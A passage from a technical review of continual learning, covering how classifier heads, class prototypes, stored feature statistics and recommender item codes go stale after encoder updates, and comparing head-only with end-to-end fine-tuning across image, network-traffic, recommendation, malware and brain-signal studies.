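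The training method also affects finer details of the features. Filus and colleagues looked for internal concepts that became inactive after the next task, and trained linear classifiers to detect them in the new features. The classifiers detected these concepts much better after training with LwF or EWC than after ordinary training or DER++, a replay method. LwF trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs, and EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

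### Labels missing from the new data

Old labels can also lose accuracy when the encoder does not move. If one head covers all labels, training it only on new listings changes its scores for old ones. Ramasesh and colleagues give a formula for this with frozen features. One gradient step changes the outputs for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η · Σ (g(x) · g(x′)) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

where the sum runs over the new examples x′, g is the feature vector and L is the loss. If old and new inputs have orthogonal features, the dot products are zero and the old outputs do not change. If the new examples are the same as the old ones, the step only continues the earlier training. Forgetting should therefore be worst when the tasks are moderately similar. In a test that blended images from a new task with those from the old one, accuracy fell most for intermediate blends.

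End-to-end fine-tuning on only some of the classes has a similar effect on the head, and the damage can be easy to repair. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took classifiers that already knew all the classes and fine-tuned them on about half of those classes in a new visual style, such as sketches. They then tested on every class in the new style. Accuracy on the classes missing from the fine-tuning data fell by 15 to 40 points.

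To find the cause, they split the probability of an absent class c into two factors:

p(c | x) = p(x belongs to some absent class) × p(c | x belongs to some absent class)

The second factor did not degrade. When the network chose only among absent classes, its accuracy rose in the first few epochs and then held steady. The first factor fell sharply, so the network assigned most images of absent classes to a class from the fine-tuning data.

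This follows from the cross-entropy gradient, which raises only the correct label's row. An absent label is never correct, so the updates only push its row down. Mai and colleagues found that the rows of absent classes moved in nearly the same direction, so their scores dropped together and stayed in the same order.

Adding a constant γ to the scores of all absent classes can therefore undo much of the damage. Suppose the marketplace's spring update contains only footwear and watches. For a picture of a lamp, the updated classifier gives "boots" a score of 4.5, "lamps" 3.0 and "rugs" 1.0. With γ = 2, the score for "lamps" rises to 5.0, which is now the highest.

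The developer has no new-style examples of the absent classes for choosing γ. One method sets γ to the average gap between the scores of the absent classes and those of the wrong fine-tuning classes. Another splits the fine-tuning classes into two groups, treats one as absent, and looks for the γ that balances accuracy between them. Each cell below gives accuracy on the absent classes, then accuracy on all classes.

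| | ImageNet classes as art and sketches | VTAB, eight datasets | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.8% / 23.6% | 57.4% / 58.3% | 65.5% / 63.8% |
| Fine-tuned on half the classes | 3.5% / 43.3% | 39.1% / 62.8% | 22.4% / 53.5% |
| γ from average score gap | 30.5% / 55.9% | 48.2% / 66.8% | 44.9% / 65.0% |
| γ from split classes | 54.0% / 57.1% | 67.8% / 57.4% | 63.1% / 72.2% |
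| Best γ, chosen on test data | 47.6% / 60.8% | 62.8% / 69.3% | 66.9% / 72.7% |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 69.8% / 71.1% | 81.3% / 80.6% | 82.9% / 82.1% |

Calibration raised overall accuracy in five of the six cases that did not use test data. The exception was VTAB, where the second method overcorrected and left accuracy slightly lower than before calibration. Even with the best γ, accuracy is 9 to 11 points lower than with fine-tuning on all classes, so calibration cannot replace labelled examples of the absent classes.

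Fine-tuning also improved the encoder for classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Mai and colleagues tested this by assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean feature vector, which bypasses the head. Their explanation is that an update shifts the features of an absent-class image much as it shifts those of similar training images. If the new style affects similar objects in similar ways, a correction learned for one also suits the other.

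This result has several limits. On Office-Home, fine-tuning on only five classes lowered the features' accuracy among the absent classes by 2.6 points, and by 7.4 points when the five classes were similar. Plain gradient descent with momentum worked at every learning rate tested, but adaptive optimisers such as Adam could ruin the model unless the learning rate was small. The experiments cover only a single update. After several updates, the scores of labels last seen at different times will have fallen by different amounts, so one constant is unlikely to correct them all.

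### Carrying stored statistics through a map

A constant correction cannot fix a head when the updated encoder has swapped its features around. A developer who still has the old listings can run them through the new encoder and refit the head on the results. If privacy rules or storage limits prevent this, the developer can instead keep summaries of the old feature vectors and convert them to the new encoder's coordinates.

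A head fitted by least squares needs only two summaries. Let F be a matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the old examples, and let Y hold their labels, with a 1 in the column of the correct class. Then

G = FᵀF,  C = FᵀY,  W = (G + λI)⁻¹C

where λ is a small penalty on large weights. This W has one column per label instead of one row.

*DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) uses these summaries to classify a stream of images that arrives faster than the network can train on it. The system adds every incoming batch to G and C, which takes little compute because it has already calculated the features to make its predictions. At regular intervals, it also fine-tunes the encoder on a small sample of recent images. G and C then no longer match the encoder's features, because they were computed before the update.

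To fix this, the system runs the sampled images through the encoder before and after the update, which gives the matrices F_pre and F_post. It then finds the matrix T that minimises

‖F_pre·T − F_post‖² + γ‖T − I‖²

The second term keeps T close to the identity matrix I, which would mean no change. This γ is unrelated to the calibration constant. The solution is

T = (F_preᵀF_pre + γI)⁻¹(F_preᵀF_post + γI)

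The system replaces G with TᵀGT and C with TᵀC, and then recomputes W.

In the three-variable example, the old features are (x1, x2) and the old target is x2. With N old examples, G is N times the identity, C is (0, N), and the head is (0, 1). If the encoder now outputs (x2, x1), the retained sample is large, and γ is small, then T is the matrix that swaps the two features. It changes C to (N, 0) and leaves G unchanged, so the new head is (1, 0) and its error is 0.

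If the encoder now outputs (x1, x3), nothing in the new features corresponds to x2, so T maps that feature to zero. C becomes (0, 0), the head predicts zero, and the error is 1. In both cases, applying the map gives the same result as refitting the head, without using any old examples.

This depends on what the retained samples contain, and those samples come from the new data. Two changes to the example show how the map can go wrong.

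| New encoder output | Retained samples | Old head | Refitted head | Head from mapped summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x2, x1) | All inputs vary independently | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (x1, x3) | All inputs vary independently | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (x2, x1) | x2 is always zero | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
| (x1, x3) | x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the third row, the samples don't show where x2 went, so the penalty leaves its weight in x2's old position, which now holds x1. The new head has weights (0, 0.5) and adds half of x1 to a prediction that should not include x1.

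In the last row, T maps x2 to 0.5·x3. This makes the old data look as if x3 had a variance of 0.25 and predicted the target perfectly, so the head gives x3 a weight of 2. On real old data, where x3 has variance 1 and is unrelated to x2, the error is 1 + 4 = 5, which is worse than keeping the old head. In DuoCL, later batches add the true variance of x3 to G, which would reduce this weight.

A large γ is safer with few samples, but it stops the map from following a real change. With γ equal to the number of retained samples, the error in the first row is 0.5 instead of 0.

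Across four datasets and three compute budgets, DuoCL's accuracy on the stream was on average 9.67 points higher than that of the best method that learns only by gradient steps. On a set of corrupted images, it scored up to 4.00 points higher than a frozen encoder with the same kind of head. DuoCL also penalises changes in the scores of earlier classes while the encoder trains, so these figures do not isolate the map's contribution.

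### Moving class prototypes

A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class prototype stores even less. Its prototypes become outdated in the same way. Prototype drift is the distance between a stored prototype and the class's true mean under the new encoder. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) describes the usual repair. The developer trains the new encoder with a penalty for differing from the old one, then fits an adapter A that maps the old encoder's features for the new training data to the new encoder's features, and applies A to each stored prototype.

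Xu and Krawczyk compared several such methods on image classifiers trained from scratch on 10 or 20 successive tasks, each with new classes and no stored images. The table gives accuracy after the last task. EWC leaves the stored prototypes uncorrected, FeTrIL keeps the encoder frozen after the first task, and the other three estimate drift.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | TinyImageNet, 20 tasks |
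|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 30.9% | 17.0% | 18.5% | 11.3% |
| FeTrIL | 34.9% | 23.3% | 31.0% | 25.9% |
| SDC | 40.6% | 32.3% | 29.5% | 26.3% |
| EFC | 43.5% | 32.4% | 34.5% | 28.4% |
| ADC | 46.5% | 35.1% | 32.3% | 18.1% |

On CIFAR-100, updating the encoder and correcting for drift beat freezing it by 6 to 12 points. On TinyImageNet the advantage was at most 3.5 points, and with 20 tasks ADC fell nearly 8 points behind the frozen encoder. Every method did worse with more tasks. Xu and Krawczyk attribute part of this decline to adapters fitted only after training, whose errors build up from one task to the next.

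They propose training two maps together with the encoder, A from old features to new and D from new to old, with the loss

‖D(z_new) − z_old‖² + ‖A(z_old) − z_new‖²

where z_old and z_new are the old and new features of the same input. The first term trains D and the encoder, while the second trains only A. A further term asks that applying one map and then the other should return the original features.

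In the three-variable example, the first term is zero if the encoder moves from (x1, x2) to (x2, x1), because D can undo the swap. If the encoder moves to (x1, x3), no D can reconstruct x2, and the term is at least 1. The term therefore penalizes discarding a feature but not rearranging features. However, the loss uses only new data, so dropping x2 is not penalized if x2 is constant in that data. Xu and Krawczyk report substantially less forgetting for networks trained from scratch, but only competitive results for pretrained networks on fine-grained classes.

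A developer can estimate the drift near each prototype instead of fitting one map for the whole space. In *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, Rao, Ha and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed set of unlabelled images, called anchors, and record how each one's feature vector moves during an update. They then shift each old class's prototype by a weighted average of these movements, giving more weight to anchors that more closely resemble the class.

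Suppose the encoder swaps its two features and an old class has its prototype at (0, 2). An anchor at (0.1, 1.9) moves to (1.9, 0.1), a shift of (1.8, −1.8). Adding this shift to the prototype gives (1.8, 0.2), close to the correct (2, 0). An anchor at (1, 0) moves to (0, 1), a shift of (−1, 1), which would move the prototype away from (2, 0). Rao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that depends on how densely the anchors cover the space and how smoothly the drift varies across it. For the marketplace, pictures of watches would be poor anchors for sandals.

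### Retraining the head on sampled features

Once a developer has a corrected mean and covariance for each old class, they can rebuild the head from them. The common method treats each class as a Gaussian distribution in feature space, draws artificial feature vectors from it, and trains the head on these and the features of the new classes, without running the encoder again.

The old statistics have to be corrected before the head is trained on samples drawn from them. In the example where the encoder now outputs (x2, x1), uncorrected samples still pair the target with the second feature, so training on them reproduces the old head, with its error of 2.

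Tran, Vargas and Than (2026), in *LCA*, use sampling to repair a mismatch caused by merging. Their system trains a small adapter for each new task, then combines the adapters by keeping, for each weight, the change with the largest magnitude. Each task also has its own head, which matched the encoder before the merge and may not match it afterwards. They retrain all the heads on samples from the class Gaussians, with the loss for each class i

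mean of ℓ(z) + λ · mean of |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)|

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss and z and z′ are random samples from the class. The second term penalises a head that handles some samples of a class much better than others. Tran and colleagues include it because some samples land far from their own prototype and close to another class's, where they would mislead the head.

On seven benchmarks, the retrained heads did better than merging alone. Tran and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the head's error, which contains a term of at least √(ln 4 / m) times the largest possible loss for m samples per class. With 10 samples, that is 0.37 of the largest loss, and with 1,000 it is 0.04. Drawing more samples takes little compute, so this term is easy to reduce. The theorem also assumes that the Gaussians are fixed and correct, which is harder to satisfy because an encoder update changes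 them.

Estimating the Gaussians is also difficult when a class has few examples. Features of length 768 can vary in 768 independent directions, but a covariance matrix estimated from 50 images captures variation in at most 49. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured the effect by building a classifier from the means and covariances of a small set of replayed images. It did worse than the network's own head, even though that head was already misaligned with the old classes. The covariances missed directions in which the full class varied, and the means lay too far from the centre.

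Rao and colleagues handle sparse covariances by mixing each one with the average over all classes and with the identity matrix. They also skip the sampling, since the best classifier for Gaussian classes has a closed formula. On a test with 1,001 classes, this mixture was as accurate as a head trained on samples, while using only the average covariance or only the individual ones was less accurate. Storing a full covariance for each of 1,000 classes takes over 4.5 GB, so they keep only the leading directions of each.

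All these methods need to know which data belong to which update. In *MePo++*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested them on streams where old and new classes arrive mixed together and each image appears once. Their baseline was DualPrompt, which adapts a pretrained vision transformer by training a small number of added inputs. Adding the head-alignment step from SLCA, which samples from class Gaussians, lowered final accuracy by 7.0 points on CIFAR-100, 3.3 on ImageNet-R and 4.6 on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to class statistics being incomplete and biased when the stream has no clear boundaries. Two alignment methods designed for such streams generally helped, and their own method, which pulls current features back towards the pretrained model's geometry, raised final accuracy by 5.8 to 7.7 points.

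A marketplace's listings are more like this mixed stream than the benchmarks with separate tasks, since boots and lamps both arrive every day. But the marketplace controls when it updates the encoder, and can then compute class statistics from a complete batch of recent listings.

### Item embeddings retrained every day

Many recommenders produce item vectors for other models to use. Those models act as the head and often belong to another team that may not know when the vectors change.

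Wang (2026), in *Cross-Day Compatibility of Daily Item Embeddings*, studied such a system in LY Corporation's advertising business. Each day the company trains new item vectors on recent behaviour, so that items which appear together in users' histories get similar vectors. A second model uses these vectors to predict which advertisements people will click. It trains on six days of logs, each paired with the vectors from the day before, so the same item appears with six different vectors.

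The vectors come from Word2Vec, which learns one vector for each item and another for the item as context. Training depends only on the dot products between the two, and rotating both sets of vectors by the same matrix leaves those unchanged. Two training runs can therefore learn the same relationships in different coordinates, as in the (x2, x1) case, even though their data largely overlap.

Wang compared ways to make the versions agree. All figures are percentage changes from independent daily training. Agreement is the cosine similarity between an item's vectors on consecutive days. Recall measures how well an item's nearest neighbours predict which items people view together the next day. Click ranking measures how accurately the second model orders the advertisements within a request.

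| Method | Agreement | Vector length | Recall | Click ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate to a common orientation | +93.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| Fit an unrestricted linear map | +124.9 | −26.7 | −58.3 | +2.8 |
| Fit a small neural network as the map | +125.4 | −21.8 | −62.4 | +2.5 |
| Same starting vector for each item every day | +51.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.2 |
| Start from yesterday's vectors | +127.0 | +102.5 | −2.3 | +3.5 |
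| Start from yesterday's vectors, rescaled daily | +126.4 | +8.2 | +15.9 | +4.0 |

A rotation preserves distances and angles within a version, so it cannot change which items are neighbours. The two flexible maps bring the versions closer together but lose more than half of the recall. A least-squares map shrinks any direction it cannot predict, as T did with x2 in the (x1, x3) case, and the shorter vectors suggest the same happened here. For vectors that several services use, the rotation is the safer repair because it gave nearly the same gain in click ranking without harming retrieval.

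Starting from yesterday's vectors avoids the orientation problem, but the vectors keep growing, and after eight days they were about twice as long as the baseline's. Rescaling them all by one common factor each day stopped most of the growth and gave the best click ranking of the 32 configurations tested, though its lead over plain warm starts was within the margin of error.

Training the second model on all the versions did little to reconcile them when they had not been aligned first. Its first layers raised the agreement of unaligned vectors by 72.6%, compared with 72.4% for the same layers untrained. For rotated vectors, the increases were 131.4% with trained layers and 120.6% with untrained ones. Wang retrained the second model for every configuration, so these results do not show how much a new version harms a model that stays fixed. The harm is probably greater, since a fixed model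 cannot adapt.

### Item codes reassigned by an updated tokeniser

Some newer recommenders replace item vectors with short sequences of codes, and predict the next item by generating its codes one at a time. A separate encoder, the tokeniser, assigns the codes. It finds the first codebook's entry that is nearest to the item's vector, subtracts that entry from the vector, finds the second codebook's entry that is nearest to the remainder, and so on.

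This makes the codes very sensitive to drift. Suppose an item's vector is a single number, the first codebook contains 0 and 10, and the second contains −5, 0 and 5. An item at 4.9 is closest to 0, leaving a remainder of 4.9, so its codes are (0, 5). If an update shifts the item by 0.2 to 5.1, it is closest to 10, leaving a remainder of −4.9, so both codes change, to (10, −5).

*Drift-Aware Continual Tokenization for Generative Recommendation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of the tokeniser changes the codes of more than 90% of existing items. The recommender learns a vector for each code, and these vectors make up most of the weights in industrial systems. When an item's codes change, what the recommender learned about it stays in the vectors for its old codes, which now describe something else. No single linear map can repair this, because items that shared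 a code before the update may have different codes afterwards.

Keeping every old code fixed avoids the disruption, but buying patterns for some items change. Feng and colleagues give the example of light strings, which people usually buy with floor lamps and tents but buy with Christmas trees in December. With fixed codes, the recommender would be slow to learn the new connection.

Their method, DACT, updates only some of the items. A small module trained with the tokeniser compares each item's old and new vectors with the latest evidence of which items people use together, and estimates the probability that the item has really changed. The tokeniser can freely change the vectors of the highest-scoring fraction, but is penalised for moving the others away from their old vectors. It is also penalised for shifting any item's first-code probabilities. Finally, DACT reassigns the codes level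 by level under rules designed to limit unnecessary changes.

DACT did better than other incremental updates on three datasets and with two recommenders. The developer still has to set the fraction of items that may move. A value chosen in a month when few items change could be too low in December, when many do.

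## Head-only and end-to-end updates compared on shifted data

Heads, prototypes and item codes need repair only if the developer updates the encoder. Several studies have compared head-only and end-to-end training on the same change in data or task. End-to-end training did better in most of these comparisons, even on later data, where feature distortion might have made it do worse.

### Later data with unchanged labels

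A mobile network can give a video call more capacity than a software download, but encryption hides which connection is which. Researchers train classifiers to infer the application from the raw bytes of a connection's first packets. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, tested such classifiers on a public collection of encrypted traffic recorded over about eleven months. They trained on connections from before 6 May 2021 and tested on those from that date onwards. The drift comes from real changes in the traffic, and the 89 application labels stay the same.

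They compared three published encoders with one of their own. As a control, they trained on a random 70% of all the connections, so that training and test data came from the same months. The table gives macro-F1.

| Encoder | Same months, head-only | Same months, end-to-end | Later traffic, head-only | Later traffic, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 48.3% | 90.2% | 38.5% | 69.9% |
| YaTC | 24.9% | 86.8% | 16.3% | 68.7% |
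| NetMamba | 13.9% | 88.2% | 7.4% | 68.3% |
| Their own | 86.9% | 90.7% | 67.9% | 72.1% |

End-to-end fine-tuning outperformed head-only updates in every case. For the published encoders, the gap arose because their pretrained features did not separate the applications. Drift did not cause it, since the gap was larger in the control than on later traffic.

Liu and colleagues' results do not show that end-to-end fine-tuning makes a model less stable and worse at generalising, as they claim. Between the control and later traffic, ET-BERT's score fell by 22.5% after end-to-end fine-tuning and 20.3% after head-only fine-tuning. For their own encoder, the drops were 20.4% and 21.8%. With head-only fine-tuning, the already low scores of YaTC and NetMamba fell by about a third and nearly half, respectively.

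Their encoder has the same architecture as ET-BERT but different pretraining. It learns to fill in missing bytes only in fields that keep their meaning over time, such as packet lengths. A contrastive loss trains it to ignore values that change with every session, and another loss penalises features that reveal when a connection took place. This pretraining cut the gap between head-only and end-to-end updates on later traffic from 31 points to 4.

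Pretraining that suits a frozen encoder is not always best for end-to-end fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues removed the contrastive loss and the penalty on time information, the head-only score fell from 67.9% to 57.3%, but the end-to-end score rose from 72.1% to 74.7%. When the 89 applications were grouped into five broad services, removing them lowered both scores.

After deployment, a network operator has no fresh labels, so Liu and colleagues updated the head using measurements of user experience in a simulated radio cell with six users. They kept the encoder frozen because noise in these measurements could distort its features. That is plausible, but they did not test it by updating the encoder too. Even with the encoder frozen, classifiers built on the three published encoders became less accurate during the updates.

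The data recommenders use drifts every day. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied product search at the shopping site Shopee, where a model ranks products by the predicted chance of a click or an order. Products and users come and go, but the set of labels (clicked or not, ordered or not) stays the same. The model had to predict each day's behaviour before training on it.

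They pretrained an encoder for 14 days on users' histories and then updated the model daily. The table shows results at the end of a 28-day stream, averaged over five runs. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked (or ordered) product above one that wasn't, so random scoring gives 0.5.

| What trains after pretraining | Click AUC | Order AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.7852 | 0.8993 |
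| Everything except the item vectors | 0.7835 | 0.8991 |
| Everything except the transformer layers | 0.7831 | 0.8997 |
| Only the head | 0.7821 | 0.8984 |
| Everything, with no pretraining | 0.7806 | 0.8941 |

On clicks, training only the head captured a third of the benefit of pretraining and full fine-tuning, compared with over 80% on orders. Orders are much rarer than clicks, so they give the encoder less to learn from.

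Wang and colleagues also followed some of the methods for 90 days. The version with frozen item vectors was competitive at first but fell behind over time. Because its transformer layers kept training, this decline shows that item vectors go stale, but not how fast a fully frozen encoder would.

When one network was trained on both the pretraining loss and the task loss, adding a daily pretraining pass before fine-tuning the whole network lowered click AUC from 0.7852 to 0.7837. The gradients of the two losses were close to orthogonal, and sometimes opposed, so each kind of training partly undid the other.

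Their solution uses two networks. The encoder trains only on users' histories. A second transformer reads the encoder's output and learns to predict clicks and orders, but sends no gradient back. It also gives each item its own adjusted vector

e_task = s · e_pre + Δ

where e_pre is the pretrained vector, s is a learned scale of at least 1, and Δ is a small learned correction that a penalty keeps at right angles to e_pre. When the encoder moves, the correction moves with it. This design reached a click AUC of 0.7867 and an order AUC of 0.9015.

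The design raised daily training time from one hour to two on the same number of A100 GPUs and doubled memory use in serving, while response time stayed at 120 milliseconds. In a two-week live test with over ten million users in each group, it increased the value of sales per user by 1.75% and advertising revenue by 1.53%. The control was the production model without pretraining, so the test did not compare the design with head-only or end-to-end fine-tuning.

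### A new task or new labels for an old encoder

The cleanest test of freezing involves no drift. In *Why Freeze the Encoder?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used data from Brightkite, a social network where 58,228 users recorded 4.7 million visits to places. They pretrained an encoder to fill in missing visits, then trained a graph network on top to predict further friendships by combining each user's vector with those of known friends. They ran two versions with the same pretrained encoder and the same settings, and kept training the encoder in only one.

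The model ranked each true friend among 100 randomly chosen non-friends. Mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the true friend's position, was 76.8 out of 100 with a frozen encoder and 87.4 with a trained one. The true friend came first in 68.2% of cases with the frozen encoder and 82.9% with the trained one.

| Cost on one L40S GPU | Frozen encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, once | 25.0 min | 25.0 min |
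| Computing the users' vectors, once | up to 2.6 min | not needed |
| Each epoch of training | 29.8 min | 65.9 min |
| Peak memory | 21.3 GiB | 40.9 GiB |

The 10.6-point gain required 2.2 times as much time per epoch and 1.9 times as much memory. The runs stopped after different numbers of epochs, so the ratio of total training times could differ from the per-epoch ratio.

The frozen version did not close the gap, even though it trained a graph network on top of the encoder and not just a linear layer. Pretraining may also have contributed little here. A network trained end-to-end from random weights reached 92.2, although with a larger batch size and separately chosen settings.

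Chen and colleagues compared frozen pretrained encoders with end-to-end training from random weights on four more datasets and found that the benefit varied with the model and the task. On Gowalla, a similar social network, the score rose from 79.8 to 87.9 with one kind of graph layer, but only from 82.5 to 82.9 with another.

They also tried to identify Amazon reviewers whose reviews other users mostly marked as unhelpful, which they treat as a sign of fraud. With the graph layer that did best in most categories, training the sequence and graph layers together raised the area under the precision–recall curve by 2.0 to 6.3 points over averaging each user's review vectors. Most of the predictive information came from the review text, which both versions encoded with the same kind of frozen text encoder. The smallest gain was in clothing, where only 1,658 users counted as fraudulent and the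 difference was within the noise.

In malware classification, the labels are families of malicious programs, and the label set grows as new families appear. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026) simulated this with Windows malware in *FARM*. They trained an encoder on eight families, with 500 programs each, and then introduced eight unseen families one at a time.

The quick update does not change the encoder. The system sets aside programs whose vectors lie far from every known family, and when at least ten of them form a dense cluster, the cluster's mean vector becomes the prototype of a new family. Once the system has at least 100 programs from the new family, the slow update retrains the encoder on them and all the original data. Average F1 on the new families was 0.85 after the quick update and 0.94 after the slow one.

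| New family | Prototype on frozen encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| vobfus | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| onlinegames | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| zlob | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| hupigon | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| imali | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| lydra | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| wannacry | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| virut | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Much of the gain comes from one family, vobfus. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.93. Vobfus often installs other malware, including two families that the encoder had been trained on, and the encoder placed it close to them. The system flagged only 20% of vobfus programs as unfamiliar. When Guldemir and colleagues trained an encoder without those two families, vobfus formed a separate cluster. As with boots and sandals in the marketplace, training on the old labels had not required the encoder to separate the new class from the old ones.

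Newer versions of the eight known families needed a smaller update. Adding prototypes for them raised average F1 from 0.90 to 0.95. Guldemir and colleagues did not retrain the encoder in this case because the system usually flags too few such programs to retrain it reliably.

### Small labelled sets

A head-only update did better than an end-to-end update when labels were scarce, though not by a clear margin. In *When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?*, Musienko (2026) studied decoders that infer imagined movements from scalp electrodes. Each person took part in at least three sessions. Musienko trained the encoder on the first session, updated the decoders with 40 labelled trials from the middle of the sequence, and tested them on the last session. To simulate a fault, Musienko mixed the electrode signals, as happens when conductive gel bridges electrodes, but left the labels unchanged.

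| Update | Accuracy, nine people | Time to fit | Accuracy, four people (second dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0 s | 0.393 |
| Gaussian head | 0.550 | 0.003 s | 0.540 |
| Linear head | 0.561 | 0.004 s | 0.525 |
| Last layer by fine-tuning | 0.521 | 0.047 s | not given |
| LoRA | 0.517 | 0.045 s | not given |
| Everything | 0.512 | 0.061 s | 0.488 |

The Gaussian head models each class as a Gaussian with a shared covariance, and a formula can update it without gradient steps. On the dataset of nine people, it scored 0.038 higher than full fine-tuning (95% interval −0.007 to 0.081). On the second dataset, it scored 0.052 higher (−0.023 to 0.147). Both intervals include zero, so these samples are too small to show that the head is better. The nine people were choosing between two movements, where guessing gives 0.5, so every method recovered very little from the badly damaged signals.

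There is stronger evidence that updating the head is better than not updating at all. The advantage averaged 0.047 across five encoder architectures and three datasets, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.073. This advantage did not carry over to real drift. In two checks without the simulated fault, the original decoder worked well in the new session, and a new head gave no reliable gain.

Musienko also prices the updates, with the score

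U = accuracy − 0.02 · (seconds to fit) − 0.05 · (labelled trials / 80)

For the nine people, accuracy minus the penalties for labels and fitting time is 0.525 for the Gaussian head, 0.523 for no update and 0.486 for full fine-tuning. The penalty for the 40 labels is 0.025, which cancels almost all of the head's accuracy gain, while the penalty for fitting time is close to zero. Updating the head is therefore only slightly better than no update, even under a severe simulated fault. Musienko recommends updating only when the new session's feature vectors have moved unusually far from the original ones. On one dataset, this rule cut the share of sessions that triggered an update from 56% to 11%.

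The best part of a recommender to freeze can also be different on small datasets. Besides the Shopee stream, Wang and colleagues used eight categories of Amazon reviews, testing on each user's final item. With their preferred pretraining, freezing only the item vectors beat training everything in all eight categories. For video games, the ranking score NDCG@50 was 0.0772 with frozen item vectors, 0.0669 with everything trained and 0.0653 with only the head trained. Training everything beat head-only training in six of the eight categories.

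On Shopee, training all the weights gave the best click predictions of the three methods. Shopee's logs are at billion scale, while most of the Amazon categories have only 18 to 28 recorded interactions per item. Each item has its own vector, so these vectors are the easiest weights to overfit when data is sparse.

The learning rate also matters more when there is little new data. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-Based Generative Recommender Systems*, trained Llama-3.2, a language model with one billion weights, to generate the next item a user will choose. They sorted Amazon reviews by date, trained the model on the earliest, and then updated it on successive smaller blocks with new users and items. Reusing the initial learning rate for the updates led to overfitting, and a rate 10 to 20 times lower worked best. They mainly compared versions of LoRA,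 so their results are more relevant to how to update a large model than to whether to update only its head.

One of these comparisons shows that a simulated change can greatly understate the difference between two methods. A popular way to limit forgetting is to freeze the adapter from each update and add a new one on top. Yoo and colleagues compared this with continually updating a single adapter. The stacked adapters scored 8% lower when the change was simulated by putting different users in each block of data, and 27% lower when the blocks followed the real order of events. The goal in recommendation is to predict people's current tastes, so keeping adapters frozen on last year's tastes can make predictions worse.

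Yoo and colleagues instead keep one adapter and penalise it for moving away from its previous state. If the loss is approximately quadratic, the penalised update gives, along each independent direction of the adapter's weights,

new value = (σ² · best value for new data + λ · old value) / (σ² + λ)

where σ² measures how strongly the new data depend on that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, a direction with σ² = 8 moves 80% of the way to its new best value, and one with σ² = 0 does not move. The penalty they recommend treats each module separately, but behaves in a similar way for small changes.

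Without a penalty, the single adapter had a higher NDCG@5, a ranking score, than a variant of the stacked design on new users (0.0116 versus 0.0101) but a lower one on users returning after an absence (0.0154 versus 0.0164). With the penalty, the single adapter outscored both on each group, with 0.0122 on new users and 0.0170 on returning users.

### What explains the pattern

Training the encoder may help more when the new task is far from what the encoder learned in pretraining. The traffic experiment tests this most directly. ET-BERT and the encoder of Liu and colleagues share an architecture, a labelled training set and a test set. Different pretraining changed the gap on later traffic from 31 points to 4. ET-BERT came with its published weights, so the two may also have seen different pretraining data, but that would still be a difference in pretraining. The friendship results also fit,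 since learning to fill in missing visits does little to make an encoder keep the details that identify friends.

Distance from pretraining also helps to explain why the traffic results differ from those of Kumar and colleagues, who found that head-only fine-tuning usually did better on unseen kinds of data across ten image shifts. Their encoders already suited the task, and end-to-end fine-tuning led by only 2 points on familiar data. With ET-BERT it led by 42 points, so distortion would have had to do far more damage to reverse the result. End-to-end fine-tuning stayed ahead on later traffic even with the better-suited traffic encoder, where it led by 4 points on familiar data. But distance is hard to judge in advance, and in the airflow experiments a larger change did not consistently widen the gap between an adapter and full fine-tuning.

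The amount of labelled data could explain most of the remaining results. Updating only the head did relatively well with 40 brain-signal trials and with rare orders, and freezing item vectors helped on the sparse Amazon data but not at Shopee's scale. However, none of these comparisons varied only the number of labels. Orders differ from clicks in more than frequency, and Amazon differs from Shopee in its users, products and task.

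Mixing the electrodes in the brain-signal test changes the input, and the experiments of Lee and colleagues suggest retraining the first layers after such a change. Musienko compared the head, the last layer, LoRA and the whole network, but not the first layers alone. The result therefore does not show whether a small update to the encoder would have beaten the head with the same 40 trials.

The gap between head-only and end-to-end updates can be large even when the labels stay fixed, as in the traffic and friendship tasks. New labels can still matter when the old ones taught the encoder to ignore the new distinction, as with vobfus. The malware comparison cannot isolate this effect, because the retrained encoder also had at least ten times as many examples of each new family. A separate test suggests that the extra examples explain only part of the gain. The frozen encoder's accuracy in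 choosing among the eight unseen families was 74.5% with five labelled programs per family, 76.8% with ten and 77.8% with twenty. Lin and colleagues' wildlife experiment is better evidence on new labels, because both updates used the same images and end-to-end fine-tuning still did much better.

Differences in tuning may explain some of the smaller gaps. In the brain-signal test, a linear head fitted to the frozen features scored 0.561, while fine-tuning the last layer scored 0.521. If these trained the same weights, as their names suggest, the fitting procedure alone changed the score by 0.04, as much as the head's lead over full fine-tuning. The head-only results on traffic may also be too low for some encoders. Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate for ET-BERT's head when the encoder was frozen, but they list a single base learning rate for YaTC and NetMamba, which had the lowest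 head-only scores. Training a linear head alone is a convex problem, so a few more runs at other learning rates would show how much of those gaps remains after tuning.

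## Compute and energy costs, and when an update pays for itself
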